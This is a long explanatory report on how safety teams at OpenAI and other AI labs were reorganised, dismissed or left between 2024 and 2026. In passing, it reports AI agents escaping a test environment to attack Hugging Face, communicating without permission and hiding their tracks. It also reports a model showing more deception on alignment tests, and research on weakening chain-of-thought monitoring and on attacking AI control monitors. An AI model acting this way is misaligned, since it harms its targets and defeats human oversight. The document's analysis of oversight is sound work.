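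People had begun leaving before May. In April, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both co-written the weak-to-strong paper, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputes this, saying he shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned the same month because he had lost trust in its leaders. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who left, besides Sutskever and Leike.

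### Five days in May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. He wrote that he expected OpenAI to develop AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman, Murati, the president Greg Brockman and his successor, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2024). Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and gave his reasons on 17 May, the day news of the dissolution came out. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company.

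Fortune reported that Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities", and that the dispute had reached a breaking point. In his view, OpenAI had let its safety work take "a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes been short of compute in the months before he resigned, he added, and had found it harder and harder to do its research. He thought OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously.

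Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. On Saturday 18 May he and Brockman published a longer answer, which did not address the complaint about compute. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes them as saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. According to the copy in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they promised rigorous testing, world-class security and continued research "targeting different timescales", and accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases.

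Kahn read this reply as a shift away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing models under development. That approach is defensible, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't by reasoning about a hypothetical one. But the weak-to-strong experiment had also used real models, and OpenAI had created the team because it expected methods that worked on current systems to fail on later ones.

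Holmes defended the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to doubt it. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research division. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may see problems earlier, and may share the compute of a project the company already wants. But they lose a manager whose main job is to argue for their work. Outsiders can also more easily notice when a separate safety team is disbanded, although such a team is easier to isolate.

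Farewell messages from this period are poor evidence of why people left. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Sutskever's praise for leaders he had tried to remove six months earlier should carry little weight, especially given his later testimony.

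### Where the people and the research went

Before the end of May, within two weeks of the team's dissolution, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. He said he would continue the superalignment mission there with a new team working on weak-to-strong generalisation, supervision of hard tasks and automated alignment research, which covered much of the programme OpenAI had dissolved.

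Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June. By September it had raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee, according to Fortune. Its name suggests his aim had not changed, but it has published so little that outsiders can't tell how much of its work concerns safety.

The weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors are a small sample of the team. Seven had left OpenAI by August 2024: Leike, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. At least four of them went to Anthropic, while Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay on the coming of superintelligence and started an investment fund. Of the five who stayed, at least Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still publishing safety research from OpenAI in 2025. Perhaps one or two of the twelve left the field. Researchers with a prominent paper get more job offers than most people,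 so the rest of the team may have fared differently.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment at OpenAI. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, in early August, the same week that Fortune reported Brockman's sabbatical. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. By then the company had disowned the threat to former employees' shares, so his statement deserves more weight than those of the people who left in May. After about six months at Anthropic, he joined Murati's start-up. OpenAI later reorganised its safety work several more times.

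OpenAI published some of the team's research after the team was dissolved. Three papers by former and remaining members came out in June and July 2024, all reporting work begun before the dissolution. They covered breaking down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million recognisable features, a model that helps people find bugs in code, and training models to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

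Later papers are better evidence that the team's research survived. In 2025, Baker and Gao published research from OpenAI on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. At Anthropic, Leike and Burns helped write a paper on drawing out what a model knows without using human labels, which directly continues the weak-to-strong research. Leike, Schulman and Jonathan Uesato, another former OpenAI researcher, studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer, a subject that the grants programme had listed.

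Researchers elsewhere took up the experiment itself, which needs only one weaker and one stronger model. OpenAI had also published code for it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in the month the team ended and tries to explain how a student can correct its teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets upper and lower bounds on the student's error. For tasks that involve predicting a quantity, and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree:

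student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. The paper also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels, which fits what Burns and colleagues had observed. But outsiders could not repeat the ChatGPT preference test, where the method had done worst, because OpenAI's data were private.

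The idea that other groups took up most was thus one that needed few resources. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody has published a list of those ideas, and research that never started leaves no code or results for another group to build on.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left the company, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024). Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* names ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Burns, Kirchner, Wu and Uesato.

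One former employee made this count four months after he resigned, relying on memory and on friends still at OpenAI. He could not say why everyone had left, but described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company published.

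An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. By October, Fortune was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a larger group than the one Kokotajlo had described.

Kokotajlo's figure is hard to compare with Kahn's report of about 25 people on the team in May, because his group of 30 covered several teams. It is also unclear whether he included new recruits or how he counted people whom OpenAI had moved to other work. He said some former members had gone to teams where they could continue similar projects. At a routine attrition rate of 10% a year, two or three of the 30 would have left in eight months anyway, which leaves 11 or 12 departures to explain if his count is right.

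The departures were a loss to OpenAI, but at least six of the ten people Goldman named went to Anthropic, where they again had advanced models and plenty of compute. However, alignment researchers at Anthropic can't inspect or delay an unreleased OpenAI model. If OpenAI is the first to build a dangerous system, a count of the whole field's staff will overstate how many people are in a position to help.

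### Why the team ended

A lack of compute helps explain why the team achieved less than it had planned, but it is a weaker explanation for why the team ended. The researchers produced a major paper on the budget they had, and about 25 of them still worked at OpenAI when it dissolved the team. OpenAI was expanding quickly and gave compute to other work, so the shortage was partly the result of a decision about priorities.

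The loss of its leaders explains when the team was dissolved. It lasted six months without Sutskever and only days without Leike. If Kahn's sources are right about Sutskever's influence, his absence also reduced the team's compute during those months, though this is uncertain because one source dated the shortage to the team's beginnings. The resignations did not force OpenAI to break up the team of 25. It could have kept the group together under a new head, as companies usually do when a manager leaves, but it dispersed the team even though it had a successor in Schulman.

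Conflict over priorities explains the most evidence. Leike gave it as his reason for leaving. According to Fortune, Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side of the company, and Kokotajlo, who was on the losing side, described the same division. The conflict would also explain why OpenAI refused the compute and did not rebuild the team.

Most of this testimony comes from people who left, and Schulman's account contradicts it. Those who were content had less reason to talk to reporters. Anthropic was an attractive employer for alignment researchers, so some might have moved there without a quarrel. The two sides may also have disagreed about how to make AI safe, as well as how much safety mattered, since Altman and Brockman were offering more testing of current models, not an end to safety research.

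Even so, more chips would probably have only delayed the break. The team's claim on OpenAI's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman, and Sutskever had begun building a case against Altman months before the team was formed.

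## OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment, 2024 to 2026

In the two years after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI reorganised most of its other safety groups, and many of their leaders left. Yet in September 2026 it held back a flagship model because of its own safety tests. OpenAI may have placed safety staff where they can influence how it trains models, or it may have lost the people and teams best able to stop the company.

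| Date | What changed | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from heading the Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI dissolved his AGI Readiness team | Other departments |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, left | Johannes Heidecke |
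| Spring 2025 | Candela left Preparedness for healthcare work at OpenAI | Several teams, with a staff committee under Sandhini Agarwal in charge of governance |
| February 2026 | OpenAI reportedly dissolved the Mission Alignment team | No known successor |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged safety and research, and Heidecke left | Mia Glaese over both, Saachi Jain over safety systems |
| End of July 2026 | The *Financial Times* says OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denies | Separate leads for each risk, under Jain |
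| About 1 October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed three safety employees | Nobody announced |

OpenAI does not publish headcounts for its safety teams, so it is hard to tell how many people most of these changes affected.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and society were for AGI. Brundage left after more than six years, and OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also disagreed with Altman about China, favouring cooperation on AI safety over competition.

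Other departments could take on the team's staff more easily than its role. After Brundage left, OpenAI no longer had a senior adviser whose job was to judge whether the company was ready for what it was building. He stayed in the field and later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

There is less evidence about Mission Alignment, a small group led by Joshua Achiam that explained OpenAI's mission to its staff and the public. OpenAI reportedly dissolved it in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. In October, Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* listed him among the year's senior departures. The group mainly did communication, so OpenAI probably lost little technical capacity by dissolving it.

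### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI was putting its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays the details. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Jain would run safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

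Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. He worked on aligning models, training them with rewards based on written rules, and testing them for dangerous abilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11 July, a day after *Wired*'s report of the merger, so the merger was not a response to the attack. It would also be unfair to blame the merger for the attack, because any weakness in the test environment from which the agents escaped almost certainly predated it.

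OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which also reported changes among the company's commercial executives. Of the ten people besides Robinson on Mint's list, only Bakalar, Heidecke and Achiam had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission. The others included the chief revenue, operating and marketing officers. Senior turnover was high across OpenAI, so a safety leader's exit is weak evidence of a disagreement over safety unless the person says so.

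### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in late 2023 to find out whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The team tested whether the models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether they could act on their own. It also worked on safeguards.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July. According to the report, OpenAI made senior staff in existing teams responsible for each kind of risk and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment, and the article later acknowledged that not asking was a mistake.

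The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks and the work continues. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. If a team is dissolved when it stops being a separate unit, the answer depends on whether the specialists still share a budget, plan their work together and have a manager concerned only with preparedness. Neither account gives those details.

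The dispute is harder to settle because an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025, when Candela stepped down, that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. The reported break-up of 2026 may therefore have finished a process that began more than a year earlier. It may also have changed very little, if the team had existed mostly in name since then.

Constantin is mainly concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together. This could matter because risks can combine. One specialist might find that a model is good, but not alarmingly good, at breaking into computers, and another that it sometimes hides what it is doing. Each result could look tolerable alone, but a model with both traits could attack a company and conceal the evidence. The agents in the summer's incidents did several such things at once, hacking into companies, communicating without permission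 and trying to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI does have people whose job is to consider the risks together. Jain receives reports from every lead. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that Agarwal chaired in 2025, reviewed test results and decided which safeguards a model needed. Its leadership rotates each year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh views. But OpenAI did not name the group's members, and a committee has less time to examine test results than a full-time team. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. That complaint predates the 2026 changes, so the Preparedness team had not solved the problem.

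### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, eleven weeks after the merger became public, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception than earlier models. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

This is the best evidence that the reorganised OpenAI can still stop a release. The safety staff found a serious problem, their head stated it publicly, and the company gave up a planned launch of a leading model while preparing for an initial public offering. If the merger had left safety staff powerless, OpenAI would more likely have released the model with added safeguards and a warning.

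This is still only one case, and in some respects an unusually easy one, because politicians and the press had been watching OpenAI closely since the Hugging Face attack and customers would not want a model that deceives them. A harder test would be a borderline result when a competitor was about to release its own model. OpenAI has not said whether the safety staff could have stopped the launch alone or needed Altman's agreement.

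The older structure had not reliably slowed releases either. In spring 2025, when safety systems still had a separate head, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI said its practices remained rigorous. That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a report on it. The Astra decision looks like an improvement on that record, though the cause could have been the reorganisation, the Hugging Face attack or worse test results.

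Formal authority also rests with people above the safety staff. OpenAI formed a board Safety and Security Committee 11 days after news broke that Superalignment had ended (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the directors on the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. He left the committee that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

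The committee's position strengthened when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before allowing the change. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The agreement with California also lets the committee halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee.

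OpenAI has not disclosed what part, if any, the committee played in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee gets most of its information from employees, so it depends on their willingness to report bad news. The dismissals that followed within days of the Astra decision could affect that willingness.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

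All three had been urging AI companies to preserve their ability to monitor how models reason. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. People and monitoring software can read these steps for signs of deception or harmful plans. The chain of thought isn't a complete record of a model's reasoning, but investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from these steps, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains.

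GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September, made this monitoring harder. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once before producing each token, which is a word or part of a word. Astra sends some information from later layers back to earlier ones, so it can do more computation before each token. A 100-layer model that uses its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory, but its written reasoning may also be shorter and harder to interpret.

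In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told critics that the amount of computation between tokens was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers were more worried about later models that might use the technique much more heavily.

The technical dispute also shows why the position of safety staff in a company matters. Developers choose a model's architecture long before they test the finished product. Someone who sees only the finished model can recommend against releasing it but is too late to influence its design. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked at the company and raised their concerns internally, but no public evidence shows that they changed Astra's design.

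Each was given a different reason for being dismissed, or at least a different version of it:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
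- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked its IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep letting its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They also denied telling *The Information*, a technology publication, about Astra's design. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and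 the C-suite".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They accused the three researchers of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and they agreed with the letter's recommendations on auditors and monitoring.

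OpenAI has not proven that the three did anything serious enough to justify dismissal. It has not disclosed what information they mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. It has told *Fortune* about a pattern of violations, and it may have legal reasons for withholding the details. But without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the breach was a major leak or a disagreement over how much to tell an auditor.

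It is also unproven that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. Korbak believes he was dismissed for his warnings about monitoring, but he infers this from the timing and the lack of a better explanation. OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three differed, but this does not show that it invented them, since people dismissed after the same investigation could have broken different rules. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence too, because a company that had retaliated would probably deny it the same way.

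Part of the dispute may be about what the rules allowed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Both sides therefore seem to accept that he shared some material, but he and OpenAI could disagree in good faith about whether it was still sensitive. The letter also contains a request that OpenAI write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and clear rules would have made either side's case easier to prove.

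OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before, including Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024. Earlier in 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Repeated disputes make retaliation somewhat more plausible. But a company with valuable secrets will also have real leaks, and people who feel they deserved dismissal seldom publicise it.

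The dismissals may discourage other employees from raising concerns, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Those who remain have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside researchers, and don't know which contact OpenAI considered unacceptable. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. Reluctance to speak up is hard to measure, and nobody has published evidence of how the dismissals affected staff behaviour.

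The loss of expertise is easier to see. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring chains of thought, as Nathan Calvin pointed out in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI lost them while its report showed that such monitoring was getting harder. The field loses much less if they continue the work elsewhere, though they can no longer argue over the design of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

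The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement with METR is evidence against the idea that OpenAI dismissed them to cut METR off, but not against the broader charge that it wanted less internal criticism. The evaluators also have less access than Altman promised in September, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

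California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same month. He alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and fast development before safety. The lawsuit could bring out internal records that neither OpenAI nor its former employees have published.

### David Robinson's argument for redundancy

Two days after the news of the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release. Heidecke and then Jain headed the Safety Systems team, though some news stories gave Robinson that title.

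Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. He argued that this makes occasional failures inevitable and that they become more serious as models become more capable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to show, before anyone built more capable models, that they would behave safely when nobody was watching.

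He took nuclear power plants and busy airports as his models. According to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI*, he argued that their operators plan slowly and use many layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also pointed out that OpenAI lacked safety specialists from aviation and nuclear power.

Redundant safety checks work only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 10% of dangerous faults. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if deadline pressure makes all three useless in 5% of launches, about 5.1% of faults get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), roughly 50 times as many.

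Adding a fourth check that fails under the same pressure would hardly help, because about 5% of faults would still get through. Protecting one of the existing three from deadline pressure would reduce that to about 0.6% (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001). Robinson's argument therefore supports having at least one group of safety staff who don't answer to the people responsible for the launch. Several groups that all report to the same research leader give less protection than the same number of independent groups would.

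AI companies can't simply copy nuclear power's layers of protection, because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than researchers understand how advanced AI models fail. Robinson acknowledges this in calling for new science. OpenAI replied that it ensures its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. But Robinson, who had seen 12 launches from the inside, left around the time of that decision and evidently did not find such pauses sufficient.

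### Separate or integrated safety teams

The main argument for integration, as with the break-up of Superalignment, is that safety researchers who work with the people training a model can ask for changes to its data and design before it is finished. A separate team may learn of a problem only after the launch date is set. The people training the model may also accept criticism more readily from someone who understands their work.

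A separate safety team has its own manager and a budget that other managers cannot easily take for product work. It can examine all the risks together. It also makes objecting less dangerous for individuals, since a team of 20 that opposes a launch is harder to dismiss than one employee. These advantages depend on the team's standing in the company, as Superalignment's trouble getting computing power suggests.

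OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing four kinds of information.

| Evidence | Would suggest that integration works | Would suggest that capacity is shrinking | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Safety staff grow at least as fast as research staff | Safety staff leave or do mostly product work | No official figures |
| Computing power | Safety projects get a stable share, and managers approve most requests | Safety requests lose out when chips are scarce | No figures |
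| Authority to delay a release | Safety staff delay launches even in borderline cases | Managers regularly overrule their objections | One cancelled release, with no account of who decided |
| Staff tenure | Experienced staff stay through several generations of models | Leaders leave or change jobs every year or so | Many senior departures |

Safety headcount could rise while the amount of safety work falls if OpenAI counts everyone in a merged division who spends some time on safety. Full-time equivalents would be more informative, especially with separate figures for work on current products and on future, more capable models. Kokotajlo's estimate of about 16 people working on long-term AGI risk in August 2024 is a rough starting point, but nobody has published a later count on the same basis.

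How OpenAI allocates computing power would show its priorities more clearly, because computing time used for safety experiments is unavailable for other work. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it invests "significant resources" in monitoring research, which is even less specific than its promise of 20% to Superalignment.

A useful record of the safety staff's authority would include the objections that managers overruled, with their reasons, and would cover objections to training plans and model designs as well as to releases. A list of delayed launches would not be enough, because staff who rarely object could succeed every time they do. The Safety and Security Committee could collect these objections without publishing trade secrets.

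Tenure is the only measure with substantial public evidence, and that evidence mostly supports the pessimistic reading. Mądry and Candela each led Preparedness for less than a year. Of the five technical staff who originally joined the Safety and Security Committee, only Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight, were still in similar roles by spring 2025. Brundage, Heidecke and Robinson had a combined total of about 15 years at OpenAI when they left.

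Not all of that experience left AI safety, and a list of departures would miss some of the losses. Mądry and Candela stayed at OpenAI but moved to reasoning research and healthcare, so the field lost some of their safety work. Weng went to Murati's start-up. The losses began well before the 2026 merger. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of safety-minded staff in May 2024. Integration may eventually give OpenAI's safety staff more influence over training, but people who expect to move within a year have little time to build the trust and knowledge this requires.

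## Safety staff leaving Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Between 8 and 14 September 2026, four researchers announced that they had left Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Their departures affected safety capacity very differently, though the press treated them as one wave of resignations over AI safety. Jacob Coxon had worked on building Anthropic's models rather than on safety. Joe Benton and Josh Engels left the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, respectively, to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind's safety team to help bring more people into AI safety.

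The announcements were closer together than the departures. DNA India (2026) reported that Engels and Chughtai had resigned within days of Coxon's warning, but Engels wrote in the post it reproduced that he had left three weeks earlier, before Coxon resigned. Benton had also left before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he had planned to write about his decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now.

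### Researchers who took their work elsewhere

At Google DeepMind, Engels worked on "post-training science and alignment stress testing", according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a finished model behaves. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that at METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from in training, whether current safeguards are good enough and whether the field is on track to solve alignment. This is close to his old subject, so he remains in the field, but he no longer works inside a company that is training a frontier model. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, either of which could have put him back inside such a company.

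Benton left Anthropic partly to show that independent checks are possible, which he could not do as an employee. He thinks governments will not find the will to restrain AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is moving. He also argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He brings METR some knowledge of how a frontier developer's safety team works, which an evaluator would otherwise have to learn from interviews and documents.

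Whether safety research suffers when it leaves a developer depends on the kind of research. Geoffrey Irving announced in December 2023 that he was leaving DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and he started there the following April. At the time he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some work is easiest to do in a company, such as experiments that need very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks people at companies come to see that work as the important part, and that companies' safety teams settle on a fairly narrow range of strategies.

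Irving also describes AISI's work on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its operators. When AISI began this research, no developer had such safeguards, so its researchers simulated them and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving was about to leave AISI, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit for alignment research, so he had an interest in believing that independent work matters. But he had worked both at AI developers and outside them, and his new view went against his earlier choice of employer.

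People also move from organizations that evaluate AI to companies that develop it. A METR researcher who had worked on its measurements of AI progress left in 2026 for OpenAI, to study how soon AI systems might improve themselves. He hoped to publish his findings to give the world some warning. Several people he knew told him that OpenAI would mainly use the results to develop AI faster. If they are right, AI safety lost a researcher even though he kept working on the same subject.

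The value of Chughtai's move depends on the work of the people he recruits. Suppose a recruit takes three years to become as productive as he was, and half of all recruits leave before then. He would have to bring in two people who would not otherwise have joined just to replace himself, and the field would produce less research in the meantime. A good recruiter can do far better than that, but the results will not be visible for years.

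The departure with the largest consequences, and one of the earliest, was that of the seven OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman did not get on.

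Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety at Anthropic by March 2026. The founders' 2021 split from OpenAI created only part of that capacity, because some of the 119 came from OpenAI and others would have found safety jobs elsewhere. But when OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, its members could move to another company with frontier models, which would have been much harder if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI.

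Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's main competitors. If that competition has made the two companies move faster, Anthropic's founders increased both the need for safety work and the number of people doing it, but nobody can measure how fast OpenAI would have moved without them.

### Coxon's warning and the answers to it

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. He worried about AI systems that design and train their own successors with little human involvement. He wanted the companies to coordinate. If that failed, he wanted more drastic measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

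Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The three years at "the lab" in the *Fortune* headline include his time at OpenAI. After four months, he was still two months away from receiving any shares, and the company went public about ten weeks after he resigned. Cynics suspected him of promoting Anthropic, which this timing makes unlikely, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

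He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He argued that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He was harsher about OpenAI, where he said people had not "deeply internalised" what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". His resignation is evidence of how some people who build these models see the future, but he wasn't reporting misconduct.

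Neither company had commented when the first stories appeared. The most detailed answer from inside Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research and had been Benton's manager. MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI “could kill us all”* (2026) quotes him as saying that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at "more than 10% within the next decade". The Indian Express later attributed this estimate to Coxon. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about what self-improvement could lead to.

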